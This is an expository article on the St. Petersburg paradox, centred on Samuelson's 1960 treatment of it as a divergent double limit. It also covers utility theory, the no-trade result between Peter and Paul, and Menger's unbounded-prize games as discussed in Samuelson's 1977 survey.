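# Samuelson's 1960 analysis of the St. Petersburg paradox as a divergent double limit

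## The game and why the order of limits can matter

The St. Petersburg paradox, a problem in decision theory and economics, concerns a coin-tossing game whose expected payoff is infinite, although hardly anyone would pay more than a small sum to play it. In 1960 the American economist Paul Samuelson analyzed the game in "The St. Petersburg Paradox as a Divergent Double Limit", published in the first issue of the *International Economic Review*. He let the number of tosses grow while the stakes shrank, and asked what happens to the price a player would pay. His argument relies on the fact that a quantity with two variables can approach different values depending on which variable is taken to its limit first.

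### The rules and the expected payoff

By tradition, Peter offers the game and pays the prizes, and Paul buys it. Peter tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss i, Paul wins 2^i units, so he wins 2 for a head on the first toss, 4 on the second and 8 on the third. The Basel mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli posed a version with a die in a letter of 1713. His cousin Daniel Bernoulli published the best-known analysis in 1738, in the journal of the St. Petersburg academy, which gave the paradox its name.

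Under the expected-value rule, a gamble is worth the sum of its prizes, each multiplied by its probability. The first head comes on toss i with probability 1/2^i and the prize is then 2^i, so every toss contributes exactly 1:

½ · 2 + ¼ · 4 + ⅛ · 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum grows without bound, so by the rule Paul should pay any finite price for a single play. Yet he has an even chance of winning only 2 units and three chances in four of winning no more than 4. According to *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), few people would pay more than 20 dollars to play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* points out that whatever Paul wins is finite, even though the expectation is infinite.

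A second derivation gives the same result. If the first toss is a tail, Paul faces the original game again with all the prizes doubled. The expected payoff E must then satisfy E = ½ · 2 + ½ · 2E, or E = 1 + E, which no finite number does. Nicolaus Bernoulli tried this method in 1714 on his die game, in which the prizes are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and play ends with the first six. In his letter, in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013), he treated an endless sum as an ordinary number and got an expectation of −1/4, which he called a contradiction.

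Some versions of the game start the prizes at 1, including Daniel Bernoulli's and the one in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010). Each toss then adds ½ to the expected payoff instead of 1. Here the first prize is 2 unless stated otherwise.

### What the price depends on

The safest way to analyze the endless game is to start with a finite one. The n-toss game stops after n tosses and pays nothing if no head has appeared. Its expected payoff is n units. Martinez and Zeilberger (2023), in *A Guide to the Risk-Averse Gambler and Resolving the St. Petersburg Paradox*, use a version that still pays 2^k after k tails in a row, which raises the expected payoff to k + 1. They dismiss the endless game as meaningless and study only finite ones. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Harris Nover, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, instead regard the endless game as the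 limit of a sequence of truncated games, each worth less than the full game.

The stake unit, y, is the money value of one unit of prize, so a first head on toss i pays y times 2^i. Paul's wealth, X, is what he owns before he buys the game. The buying price, V, is the most he would pay, which leaves him as well off playing as not playing. Under the expected-value rule, V is n times y and does not depend on X.

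Daniel Bernoulli thought this last point plainly wrong. In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954), the English translation of his 1738 paper, he imagines a very poor man with a lottery ticket that yields either nothing or 20,000 ducats, with equal chances. The poor man would do well to sell the ticket for 9,000 ducats, and a rich man would do well to buy it at that price, although its expected value is 10,000 ducats for both. The two men differ in how much use they have for the money. A utility function expresses this by assigning a worth to each level of wealth, and it is concave when each further dollar adds less than the one before. Bernoulli supposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what its owner already has, which makes the utility function logarithmic.

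A player with 100 ducats who stakes 50 on a fair coin will end with 50 or 150. The average is still 100, but with logarithmic utility the gamble is worth only the square root of 50 × 150, or less than 87 ducats. For a player who starts with 200 ducats, the same bet is worth little more than 6 ducats less than keeping the 200.

For the St. Petersburg game, the buying price under logarithmic utility is the V that solves

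½ log(X − V + 2y) + ¼ log(X − V + 4y) + ⅛ log(X − V + 8y) + … = log X

In the n-toss game the series stops after n terms, plus a last term, log(X − V) divided by 2^n, for the case in which no head appears. The infinite series has a finite sum because the probabilities halve at every toss while the logarithm of the prize rises only by equal steps. With a stake unit of one dollar, a player who owns $1,000 would pay about $10.95, and a player who owns $1 million about $20.88. For a first prize of one ducat, Bernoulli valued the game at about three ducats for a man who owns ten, four for one who owns a hundred and six for one who owns a thousand. These figures are what the game is worth to somebody who already holds it, but he noted that the buying price differs very little from this when the fortune is large. Even with logarithmic utility, prizes that grow fast enough make the expected utility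 infinite, which led later authors to consider utility functions with an upper bound.

Bernoulli also said that the older expected-value rule is approximately right when a player's wealth is very large compared with the greatest possible gain, because the utility curve is nearly straight over the range of possible outcomes. In the n-toss game the greatest gain is y times 2^n, where y is the stake unit, so reducing y lowers it and each extra toss doubles it.

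### Peter's purse and the shrinking stake

An older and more direct objection to the infinite price is that Peter cannot pay out more than his bankroll. Daniel Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1731 that one has to know this sum before valuing the game, though Nicolaus had already told him that the other player's wealth could not settle the matter. In *The Petersburg Paradox*, the game theorist Lloyd Shapley (1972) argued that no rational person would believe in the promised payoff, so refusing to pay a large entrance fee is no evidence against valuing gambles by the expected amount of money.

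A limited bankroll greatly lowers the price. *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* puts the expected payout at about $15 when the first prize is $1 and payouts stop at about a billion dollars. According to Neugebauer's *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* (2010), the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson put the fair price at N/2 when Peter owns 2^N, so doubling Peter's fortune adds half a unit to the price. In 1889, Joseph Bertrand proposed getting around the objection that Peter's money is limited by having him stake something less scarce than coins, such as grains of sand or hydrogen atoms.

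Bertrand's proposal makes y very small so that n can be very large. Samuelson's 1960 paper considers what happens as y goes to 0 and n goes to infinity. Under the plain expected-value rule, the game's value depends on the product ny.

### Two orders, two answers

An iterated limit takes one variable to its limit first and the other afterwards. If we hold the number of tosses n fixed, say at a thousand, and let the stake unit y shrink to 0, the product ny also goes to 0. This is true for any fixed n, so the iterated limit is still 0 when n then grows.

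If the order is reversed and the stake unit is fixed at one grain of sand, the product grows past every bound as the number of tosses increases. The same is true for any positive y, however small, so shrinking the unit afterwards does not bring the value down. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* similarly observes that a player who follows the expectation must prefer even a tiny fraction of such a gamble to an arbitrarily large fixed payment.

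The double limit is stricter because the quantity must approach the same value along every path that takes both variables to their limits together. For ny, the definition in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Double limit* requires a number A such that, for every margin of error ε, there are a number of tosses N and a stake δ for which ny lies within ε of A whenever n is above N and y is positive but below δ. Two paths with different results therefore show that no such number exists. The table shows the results for three paths.

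| Path | ny at n = 100 | ny at n = 10,000 | ny at n = 1,000,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 1/n² | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| y = 1/n | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y = 1/√n | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | infinity |

On all three paths, the number of tosses grows without bound and the stake unit shrinks to zero. The result depends on how fast the unit shrinks relative to the growth in tosses. The product can also take values other than the 1 in the middle row, since the path y = c/n holds it at c for any positive c.

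The failure comes from the first iterated limit. To bring ny below 0.01, the stake unit must be smaller than 0.01/n. This bound shrinks with each additional toss, so no unit is small enough for every n. If one unit had been small enough for every n, the double limit would also have been 0, by a theorem that Habil proves in *Double Sequences and Double Series*.

The two iterated limits can agree even when the double limit does not exist, so comparing the two orders is not always a sufficient test. Habil gives the example nm/(n² + m²), where n and m both go to infinity. Taking the limits in either order yields 0, but the expression equals ½ whenever n equals m, so it has no double limit. If a quantity never falls as either variable advances and stays below some ceiling, the two iterated limits and the double limit all exist and agree. The product ny does not meet this condition, because more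 tosses increase it and a smaller unit reduces it.

Mathematicians use "divergent" both for a quantity that goes to infinity on every path and for one, like ny, that has no single limit.

### An example with rounds and a bankroll

The next example does not come from Samuelson's paper. The stake unit stays at 1, while the number of rounds, n, and Peter's bankroll, 2^L units, both grow. If Paul wins more than the bankroll, Peter gives him all of it.

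If n is at most L, Peter can pay every prize in full and the expected payoff is n. When n is greater than L, the prizes after round L stop growing while their probabilities keep halving, so the extra rounds add ½, then ¼, then ⅛, and so on. The expected payoff therefore approaches L + 1 as n increases with L fixed.

Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, did a calculation of this kind in a 1728 letter reproduced in the *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli*. He started the prizes at 1, capped them at 2^24 coins and found an expectation of 13. Doubling all his amounts gives a first prize of 2 and a cap of 2^25, so the formula L + 1 gives 26, twice Cramer's figure. The finite game of Martinez and Zeilberger is the same gamble in another form, since its consolation prize of 2^k after k tails equals what Peter would pay for any longer run if he had only 2^k units.

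The expected payoff becomes infinite when the number of rounds and the bankroll both go to infinity, whichever grows first. If the bankroll grows first, the expected payoff is n, which becomes infinite as the rounds increase. If the rounds grow first, it is L + 1, which becomes infinite as the bankroll increases. The path doesn't matter either, because the expected payoff is never less than the smaller of n and L, and both grow without bound.

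Now let Paul pay for the game, at a price of n units. That is the expected payoff of the n-toss game when Peter can cover every prize, so it looks like a fair price. For a bankroll of 1,024 units (L = 10) the figures are these:

| Rounds (n), also the price | Expected payoff | Paul's expected net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 11 | 10.5 | −0.5 |
| 12 | 10.75 | −1.25 |
| 20 | 11.00 | −9.00 |
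| 100 | 11.00 | −89.00 |

If the bankroll grows first, it eventually covers all n rounds and Paul's expected net gain is 0, whatever the value of n. If the number of rounds grows first, Paul pays one more unit for each additional round while his expected payoff never exceeds L + 1, so his expected net gain falls without bound. A larger bankroll delays this fall but doesn't prevent it. If both grow together with n always equal to L + 1, his expected net gain stays at −½.

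So subtracting the price turns a quantity that has the same limit on every path into one that has no double limit. A claim that the price n is fair "in the limit" has no definite meaning until its author specifies which variable goes to the limit or, if both do, their relative speed.

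## What Samuelson showed in 1960

Bertrand's grains of sand would make it easier for Peter to pay, but they also change the bet for Paul. If even a long run of tails wins him a sum that is small relative to his wealth, he should nearly follow the expected-value rule, which produced the infinite price. In Neugebauer's summary, Samuelson showed that cutting the required resources to a small positive amount does not resolve the paradox, because the number of tosses still has no limit.

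Samuelson's starting point is the buying price V as a function of the number of tosses n, the stake unit y and Paul's wealth X. For a utility function U, the price of the n-toss game solves

½ U(X − V + 2y) + ¼ U(X − V + 4y) + … + (1/2^n) U(X − V + 2^n y) + (1/2^n) U(X − V) = U(X)

The left side is Paul's expected utility if he buys the game, and the right side is his utility if he keeps his money. The earlier logarithmic equation is a special case. Samuelson's argument requires only that utility rise with wealth and that its graph have a definite positive slope at X, with no corner there.

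### Small stakes and the expected value

Samuelson credited the central result to Robert Solow, a fellow MIT economist. If a gamble has finitely many prizes and the utility function is smooth, V/y, the price measured in stake units, approaches the expected payoff in those units as y goes to 0. For the n-toss game, the limit is n.

To derive this, treat V as a function of y and differentiate both sides of the equation with respect to y. The term for toss i becomes

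(1/2^i) · U′(X − V + 2^i y) · (2^i − V′)

and the last term becomes −(1/2^n) · U′(X − V) · V′. The right side does not depend on y, so all these terms add up to zero. Now set y = 0. The prizes are then worth nothing, V is 0, and every slope U′ is taken at the same point, X. Each toss contributes (1/2^i) · 2^i = 1, and the probabilities multiplying V′ add up to 1, which leaves

U′(X) · (n − V′) = 0

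Since U′(X) is positive, V′ must equal n. And because V is 0 when y is 0, V′ at y = 0 is the limit of V/y as y approaches 0.

The result no longer depends on Paul's utility function or his wealth. A poor man and a rich man who would pay very different sums for a game played in ducats will offer almost the same number of grains for a game played in grains. Daniel Bernoulli's remark about players whose wealth is large compared with the greatest prize contains the idea. Neugebauer reports a closer forerunner in Pierre-Simon Laplace, who showed in 1820 that the utility-based value of a risk approaches its mathematical expectation as the risk is divided into smaller and smaller parts, and who built a theory of insurance on this.

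How small the unit has to be depends on n. If U has a second derivative, a further step of the same expansion gives

V/y ≈ n − ½ · y · r · s²

where r = −U″(X)/U′(X) measures how sharply the utility function bends at X, and s² is the variance of the prize in units. For logarithmic utility r is 1/X. The variance of the n-toss game is 2^(n+1) − 2 − n², which is 1,946 for ten tosses and about 2.1 million for twenty. Suppose that Paul has $1,000 and logarithmic utility, and that we want his price to fall within a hundredth of a unit of n. For ten tosses a unit of about one cent is small enough. For twenty tosses it has to be about a thousandth of a cent. In long games each further toss roughly halves the unit required, so no single unit is small enough for every n.

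### The price in units and the price in money

The lack of a common bound made the result for the product ny depend on the path, but it does not have this effect on V/y, because an extra toss can only raise the price. The toss replaces an outcome that pays nothing with an even chance of a large prize.

In the 101-toss game, V/y approaches 101 as the unit y shrinks, so there is some unit δ below which Paul would pay more than 100 units. At the same unit, he would pay still more for any longer game. V/y therefore exceeds 100 whenever n is at least 101 and y is below δ, whatever path n and y take. The same reasoning works for any number in place of 100, so V/y diverges in the simpler of the word's two senses. It goes to infinity along every path, and also if the two limits are taken one after the other, in either order.

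The price in money behaves quite differently. The table gives prices for a player with $1,000 and logarithmic utility.

| Stake unit | 10 tosses, in units | 20 tosses, in units | No limit on tosses, in units | No limit on tosses, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 9.3 | 10.9 | 11.0 | 10.95 |
| $0.001 | 10.0 | 19.3 | 20.9 | 0.021 |
| $0.000001 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 30.8 | 0.000031 |

In the columns for ten and twenty tosses, the price in units approaches the expected payoff as you read down, as Solow's result implies. In the column for the unlimited game, the price in units keeps rising, but the price in money falls from $10.95 to about 2.1 cents and then to a small fraction of a cent.

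The 20.9 units in the second row are also what a millionaire would pay when the unit is one dollar. This is a special property of the logarithm. Subtracting log y from both sides of the equation for V divides every sum of money in it by y:

½ log(X/y − V/y + 2) + ¼ log(X/y − V/y + 4) + … = log(X/y)

Only the ratios X/y and V/y remain. Cutting the unit to a thousandth therefore has the same effect on the price in units as making Paul a thousand times richer. When X is large compared with y, the solution for the unlimited game is close to

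V/y ≈ log₂(X/y) + 0.94

Halving the unit adds about one to the price counted in units, but each unit is worth half as much, so the price in money, V, nearly halves. V therefore goes to 0 as the unit shrinks, even with no limit on the tosses. A game with a limit is always worth less than the unlimited game at the same unit, so its price also goes to 0. Under logarithmic utility, then, V goes to 0 on every path, just as V/y goes to infinity. The same holds for any smooth utility function that gives the unlimited game a finite expected utility.

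The two orders of limits therefore conflict under the expected-value rule, where V is ny. The conflict disappears once Paul's utility function is concave enough to give the endless game a finite price.

None of this helps Bertrand, because Paul's offer stays finite and the expectation stays infinite however small the unit is. The smaller unit doesn't help Peter much either, since the same bankroll covers just under ten more tosses. Neugebauer mentions banknotes as another solution, because a central bank can print them without limit, but concedes that the shortage of resources is a valid objection in real terms.

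### Why Peter and Paul do not trade

Samuelson also considered the seller's side of the contract. Peter's asking price is the sum that leaves him as well off selling the game as not selling it. If his utility function is concave, he asks for at least the expected payoff, ny, with any excess compensating him for the risk. If Paul's is also concave, he will pay at most ny. When at least one of the two functions is nonlinear, the asking price is higher than the buying price. Samuelson concluded that the contract would be made at an equilibrium level of "zero intensity", meaning that it would not be made at all.

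With no limit on the tosses, the gap between what Peter must charge and what Paul will pay is infinite, because Peter's expected loss is infinite and no finite payment makes up for it. The gap can be enormous even in a short game. With twenty tosses and a unit of one dollar, the largest prize is $1,048,576. If both men have $1,000 and logarithmic utility, Peter refuses any contract that could take everything he has, because his utility falls without bound as his wealth approaches zero. He must therefore charge more than $1,047,576, while Paul offers about $10.95.

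The argument applies far beyond this game. Two risk-averse people who agree on the probabilities and do not enjoy gambling will not bet with each other unless the bet offsets some other risk. The argument depends on Peter disliking risk and paying in full.

If Peter is indifferent to risk, he asks $10 for the ten-toss game at a dollar a unit and Paul offers $9.30, so they still don't trade. But at a unit of a tenth of a cent, the difference is only about a millionth of a dollar. Slight pleasure in the game would close that gap, so the no-trade result is fragile for finite games with small stakes. In the unlimited game, however, a risk-neutral Peter still has no finite asking price. He would have to like risk to have one. Neugebauer points out that the standard labels become odd here. A seller who holds out for 2^1000 dollars counts as risk-seeking, because that is less than the infinite expectation,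 and a buyer who would pay as much counts as risk-averse.

The second assumption matters more. Suppose Peter is risk-neutral, sells the unlimited game at a dollar a unit, and can pay out at most $512. His expected payout is then $10. If Paul has logarithmic utility and $1,000, and believes Peter will honor every prize, he will pay up to $10.95, so any price between $10 and $10.95 suits both. With logarithmic utility, such a sale is possible roughly whenever Peter's maximum payout is less than Paul's wealth. But the game Paul actually buys is capped, unlike the one described to him. If he knows about the cap, he will offer less than $10 and no trade takes place.

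A 1981 simulation by the psychologist Lola Lopes, described by Neugebauer, shows roughly what sellers would need to charge. Each of 100 imaginary businesses sold the game to a million customers and closed if its balance fell below −$10,000. Only 19 survived at a fee of $25, while 90 survived at $100, with an average gain of $55.9 million. A seller who can close rather than cover large losses may well make a good profit at a finite price, but only if customers will pay it. With a first prize of $2 and logarithmic utility, a fee of $25 would attract only people who own more than $17 million.

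The no-trade result explains why there is no market in St. Petersburg games. It does not show that Paul's low offer is reasonable, because it derives that offer from his utility function. It is also relevant to a disagreement between Nicolaus and Daniel Bernoulli. Neugebauer notes that Nicolaus wanted a fair price to leave both Peter and Paul indifferent, whereas Daniel's method valued the game for Paul alone. If Peter's asking price is always above Paul's buying price, no price can satisfy Nicolaus's condition.

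### Small bets without expected utility

Solow's result uses expected utility, in which Paul weights the utility of each outcome by its probability. Samuelson argued that the conclusion holds more widely because, under any smooth way of valuing gambles, a small enough bet is worth its expected value.

Suppose a gamble will leave Paul with one of m equally likely amounts of wealth, x₁, …, x_m. Let F(x₁, …, x_m) be the sure wealth he finds exactly as good as the gamble. Two properties of F are hard to dispute. Swapping any two amounts doesn't change F, because the outcomes are equally likely. And if all the amounts are the same, F equals that amount.

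Now suppose that F is differentiable at the point where every outcome equals X. Because F is symmetric, its m partial derivatives there are equal. Raising every outcome by a dollar raises F by a dollar, so the derivatives add up to 1 and each is 1/m. A small gamble with prizes yz₁, …, yz_m therefore changes F by y times the average of the z's, apart from an error that becomes negligible relative to y. That average is the expected value of the z's, so V/y approaches it as y approaches zero.

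If the probabilities are unequal but rational, one must also write them over a common denominator and split each outcome into equally likely copies. In the three-toss game there are eight equally likely sequences of heads and tails. Four begin with a head and pay 2 units, two pay 4, one pays 8, and the sequence of three tails pays nothing. The payoffs total 24 units, so the expected payoff is 24/8 = 3. The n-toss game has 2^n equally likely sequences, so its probabilities are always rational. To handle irrational probabilities, one would have to approximate them by rational ones and assume that F varies continuously.

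If F also ranks a longer game above a shorter one, the earlier argument about targets applies unchanged and V/y again goes to infinity on every path. Bertrand's proposal would then fail for a very large class of players, whether or not they maximize expected utility. Samuelson described the argument as heuristic, and its weak point is the assumption of smoothness, which does not follow from the usual requirements of rational choice. Dekel (1986), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty*, constructed preferences that satisfy plausible axioms, weaker than those of expected utility, but that no differentiable function represents. His example concerns smoothness in the probabilities, whereas Samuelson's argument needs smoothness in the prizes, but both are extra assumptions.

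Machina (2000), in *Payoff Kinks in Preferences Over Lotteries*, distinguished two kinds of kink, or corner, that a valuation can have as the prizes vary. At a "locally separable" kink, the effect of slightly changing several outcomes together is still the sum of the effects of changing each alone. Expected utility allows such kinks, and Machina lists ordinary things that can cause them, namely tax brackets, the option of going bankrupt and the planned purchase of something large and indivisible.

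Suppose that Paul's utility has a corner at his present wealth, so that each dollar lost counts twice as much as a dollar gained. He would then pay about 2.46 units for the three-toss game instead of 3, and shrinking the unit does not bring him any closer to 3. A bet that Samuelson once offered a colleague, which Neugebauer recounts, shows the same thing more simply. The colleague had an even chance of winning 200 or losing 100, and refused. Somebody with smooth utility who refuses this bet must still accept it when both sums are small enough. If losses count three times as much as gains, he will refuse it at any size. (The colleague was willing to play a hundred times over. Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty*, treated the general pattern, refusing one favorable bet but accepting a long series, as a misreading of the law of large numbers.)

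But this kind of kink does not save Bertrand's argument. When losses count double, the price v, in units, is the one at which the expected gain above v is twice the expected shortfall below it. The difference between the two, n − v, therefore equals the expected shortfall. No prize is negative, so the shortfall cannot exceed v, and v must be at least n/2. The price therefore still grows without bound as the number of tosses increases.

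The symmetry argument can fail when kinks are "locally nonseparable". Such kinks arise in rank-dependent valuations, which sort the outcomes from best to worst and weight each by its rank as well as its probability. If a chance p of doing at least as well as some outcome counts as p², the better result of a fair coin toss has weight ¼ and the worse one ¾, so a bet to win or lose y is worth −y/2, however small y is. The symmetry argument fails here because F has no single slope at X. If one of two equal outcomes rises a little, it becomes the better one and has weight ¼, but if it falls a little, it becomes the worse one and has weight ¾. Machina showed that expected utility cannot have such kinks, and that rank-dependent valuations that vary smoothly with the probabilities have them at every lottery.

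Applied to the St. Petersburg game, the same rule gives the prize 2^i a weight of 3/4^i. If Paul otherwise values money in proportion to its amount, the unlimited game is worth

3 · (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 3 units

This is true at any stake unit, so V/y approaches 3 along every path where n goes to infinity. Whether the value is finite depends on the prizes as well as the weights. If the prizes had been 4^i instead of 2^i, each toss would have added 3 units to the value, and the sum would again have been infinite.

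## How the 1977 survey differs from the 1960 paper

Samuelson's 1960 limits concern prizes that double with each toss. For a player with logarithmic utility, the price in money falls to zero along with the stake unit, but this result requires the unlimited game to have a finite expected utility. Karl Menger showed in 1934 that, for any utility function without an upper bound, prizes that grow fast enough make the expected utility infinite. In *St. Petersburg Paradoxes*, his 1977 survey in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, Samuelson ranked Menger's argument above everything else written on the game since Daniel Bernoulli.

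### A history with a verdict

Samuelson subtitled the survey "Defanged, Dissected, and Historically Described". He judged that "nothing earthshaking" was added between 1738 and Menger's "quantum jump in analysis". That period includes Laplace's 1820 result on dividing a risk into small parts, the forerunner of the limit that Samuelson had credited to Solow.

Samuelson called Menger's paper "a modern classic that stands above all criticism", but objected to its tone. Menger repeatedly wrote that no "normal" or "sane" person would stake a fortune on such games, and Samuelson said he would use such phrases more sparingly. His objection has some merit, because the paradox depends on a claim about what people would pay, and calling a refusal sane does not explain why it is reasonable.

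| | 1960 paper | 1977 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 7 pages | 32 pages |
| Question | What happens to the price as the tosses increase and the stakes shrink? | What have writers since the Bernoullis established about the paradox? |
| Method | Limits of an equation for the buying price | History and criticism, with some mathematics |
| Prizes | Double with each toss | Also include prizes that grow much faster |
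| Utility | Any smooth function that rises with wealth | The properties a function needs to avoid the paradox |
| Conclusion | A smaller unit does not remove the paradox, and Peter and Paul do not trade | Menger's argument holds, and bounds above and below avoid the paradox |

### Prizes that outrun the logarithm

Peters (2011) quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 summary of Menger's argument. If utility has no upper bound, for every toss i there is some sum of money with a utility of at least 2^i. If that sum is the prize for a first head on toss i, each toss adds at least (1/2^i) · 2^i = 1 to the expected utility, just as each toss of the original game adds 1 to the expected payoff. The total is therefore infinite.

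How fast the prizes must grow to make expected utility infinite depends on the utility function. Prizes of 4^i are enough for the square-root function Cramer had suggested. The logarithm rises much more slowly, so the prizes have to grow as e^(2^i). With a stake unit of one dollar, the first four are $7.39, $54.60, $2,981 and about $8.9 million.

To see what the stake unit does here, suppose that Paul receives the game for free. Toss i contributes

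(1/2^i) · log(X + y·e^(2^i)) > (1/2^i) · (2^i + log y) = 1 + (log y)/2^i

Each toss adds a 1 to the sum, while the terms containing y total no more than log y in magnitude, however many tosses there are. A unit of a millionth of a dollar, for example, lowers the sum by less than 14. The expected utility is therefore infinite for any positive unit.

### What Paul would pay and what he would have to receive

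An infinite expected utility does not mean Paul would pay an infinite price. Peters, a physicist who defends the logarithm as a description of growth under repeated play, objects that Menger counted the utility of the prizes but ignored the cost of the ticket. The logarithm of wealth falls without bound as wealth approaches zero, so a player with logarithmic utility never pays a price that could leave him with nothing.

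Peters also points out that Menger scaled the prizes to the player's wealth, W, with a payout of W·e^(2^i) − W. The smallest prize is then about 6.4 times what the player owns, so he could stake his whole fortune without any chance of a loss. It is not obvious that a normal person would refuse.

Varma (2013), in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, answers with a distinction from a footnote in Samuelson's survey. The buying price, V, is what Paul would pay for the game. Bernoulli and Menger mostly asked a different question, namely how much Paul would have to receive to be as well off as if he had the game for free. Call this sum the compensation, C. In the unlimited game it solves

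U(X + C) = ½ U(X + first prize) + ¼ U(X + second prize) + …

For the original game the difference hardly matters. With logarithmic utility, $1,000 and a unit of one dollar, V is $10.95 and C is $10.97. For Menger's prizes it matters a great deal:

| Stake unit | Tosses | Buying price (V) | Compensation (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 5 | $873 | $3,670 |
| $1 | 10 | just under $1,000 | $562,000 |
| $1 | 20 | just under $1,000 | $12.3 billion |
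| $0.000001 | 5 | $306 | $423 |
| $0.000001 | 10 | $994 | $112,000 |
| $0.000001 | 20 | just under $1,000 | $2.4 billion |

The compensation Paul needs grows without bound, but his buying price cannot exceed his wealth. Peters is therefore right to reject Arrow's summary, which ends by saying that the player would pay any finite amount, because a player with logarithmic utility would not. But Peters is wrong to reject Samuelson's statement that a "Super-Petersburg game" makes "the compensation Paul needs" infinite.

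The objection does not successfully defend logarithmic utility either. A player with logarithmic utility would turn down a guaranteed trillion dollars to play Menger's unlimited game with each unit of payoff worth a dollar, even though he has an even chance of winning $7.39 and three chances in four of winning no more than $54.60. Some unbounded utility functions make the buying price infinite. Suppose that Paul can borrow freely, that his utility is log(1 + x) when his wealth x is positive, and that each dollar of debt lowers his utility by one unit. This function is smooth and concave, but any finite price lowers his utility by only a finite amount, so he would pay it to play Menger's game.

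### The double limit diverges again

With doubling prizes and logarithmic utility, V goes to 0 on every path. With Menger's prizes, the result depends on which limit is taken first. For a fixed number of tosses, Solow's limit still applies, and V goes to 0 as the unit shrinks. If the number of tosses grows while the unit is fixed, V approaches X, Paul's entire wealth, and shrinking the unit afterwards does not lower it.

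Other paths give values in between. Let the stake unit be e^(−2^(n−1)) dollars in the n-toss game. The last prize is then e^(2^(n−1)) dollars and has a probability of 1/2^n, so it adds about ½ to Paul's expected utility. The prize before it is one dollar, and all the earlier ones are smaller still, so they add almost nothing when n is large. The price therefore approaches the solution of

log(X − V) + ½ = log X

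which is 39% of his wealth. If the unit is e^(−2^n) dollars instead, the largest prize is one dollar and V goes to 0. So for a player with concave utility, the price in money can have the same dependence on the path that ny has under the expected-value rule. The compensation behaves even more like ny, since its two iterated limits are 0 and infinity.

An upper bound on utility removes the conflict for every schedule of prizes. For a large enough number of tosses m, the chance of a longer game is tiny, so the bound ensures that prizes after toss m add very little to expected utility. A small enough unit then makes the first m prizes negligible too. At that unit, Paul will pay almost nothing for the unlimited game and less for any shorter one, so V goes to 0 on every path.

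### Does utility have a bound?

Arrow argued that a utility function must be bounded both above and below, and according to Neugebauer, Samuelson's survey also discusses this double bound. One reason for the bounds is that expected utility cannot rank two gambles that are both infinitely good. Another is the continuity axiom, a standard assumption of expected utility theory, which requires that if Paul prefers C to B and B to A, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to him as B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a check for $1, a check for $2 and a prize of infinite utility. No mixture of the $1 check and the prize is exactly as good as the $2 check, because any positive chance of the prize makes the mixture better, and a zero chance leaves only the $1.

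The argument works only if the axiom covers gambles with infinitely many prizes, because a gamble with finitely many finite prizes never has infinite expected utility. Someone who takes Menger's game seriously can reply that the game is a reason to give up the axiom.

The lower bound on utility guards against a mirror image of Menger's game. Suppose a first head on toss i leaves Paul with e^(−2^i) of his wealth. If he starts with $1,000, he has an even chance of keeping $135, one chance in four of keeping $18 and one in eight of keeping 34 cents. His expected logarithmic utility is minus infinity, so he would give up all but a cent to escape the gamble, even though it would leave him with at least 34 cents seven times in eight.

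The bounds themselves are much harder to locate. Suppose Paul's utility is logarithmic up to a wealth of $1 billion and flat above it. If he owns $1,000, his compensation for Menger's unlimited game at a dollar a unit is about $4,060. With the ceiling at $1 trillion, it is about $6,790. Both figures are finite, and neither looks absurd for a gamble with one chance in eight of winning at least $8.9 million, but the theory gives no reason to prefer one ceiling over the other.

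Yukalov (2021), in *A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox*, reports the philosopher Robert Martin's objection that any limit on utility would differ between people and circumstances, and that some people always want more money. Yukalov also mentions a biological argument for a limit: neurons can fire only so fast, so sensations must level off. That would limit how good a prize can feel, but people also want money for things they will never feel, such as the welfare of their descendants. Seidl (2012) accepts that only a bounded utility function avoids the paradox, and regards the proposed solutions as disguised attempts to supply the missing behavioral justification for the bound. This seems fair, since Menger's argument shows what a bound would achieve but gives no independent evidence that people's utility has one.

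### Can Peter keep his promise?

A bound on utility would be unnecessary if Paul could dismiss the game as a fraud. Shapley made this charge in a paper published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 1977, the year of Samuelson's survey. The charge is considerably stronger with Menger's prizes, because even if Peter pays in hydrogen atoms, as Bertrand proposed, the eighth prize exceeds the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Paul reaches the eighth toss once in 128 games on average.

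One reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia is that Peter needs only a credible promise to raise the money once the coin has landed, since Paul's winnings are always finite. Alan Hájek and the psychologist Michael Smithson add that doubt about whether Peter will pay does not make the expected utility finite. If Paul thinks there is one chance in a million that Peter will honor every prize, the expected utility is a millionth of infinity, which is still infinite.

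This second reply assumes that Paul's trust in Peter never falls below some positive probability, however large the prize. Suppose instead that Paul thinks Peter will pay the prize for toss i with probability 1/2^i, because larger promises are less believable. If that prize has a utility of 2^i, toss i contributes (1/2^i) · (1/2^i) · 2^i = 1/2^i to the expected utility, and the total over all tosses is 1. Paul then gives zero probability to Peter being willing to pay every prize, however large. That is reasonable to believe when the prizes are paid in money or atoms, so Shapley's charge succeeds for such payments.

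The argument from limited resources is less convincing when the prizes are not goods. The game theorist Robert Aumann, in a comment published in the same journal in 1977, pointed out that a lottery ticket might lead to religious, aesthetic or emotional experiences, such as entering a monastery, climbing a mountain or doing research that could have spectacular results. The finite supply of atoms does not obviously limit the value of such experiences. This does not show that their value is unlimited, and Neugebauer lists Aumann's comment among the works that support a bounded utility function. But if the prizes can be experiences, Peter's limited wealth no longer rules out the game, and anyone who wants a finite price has to defend a bound on utility.

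### Three ways of citing the 1960 paper

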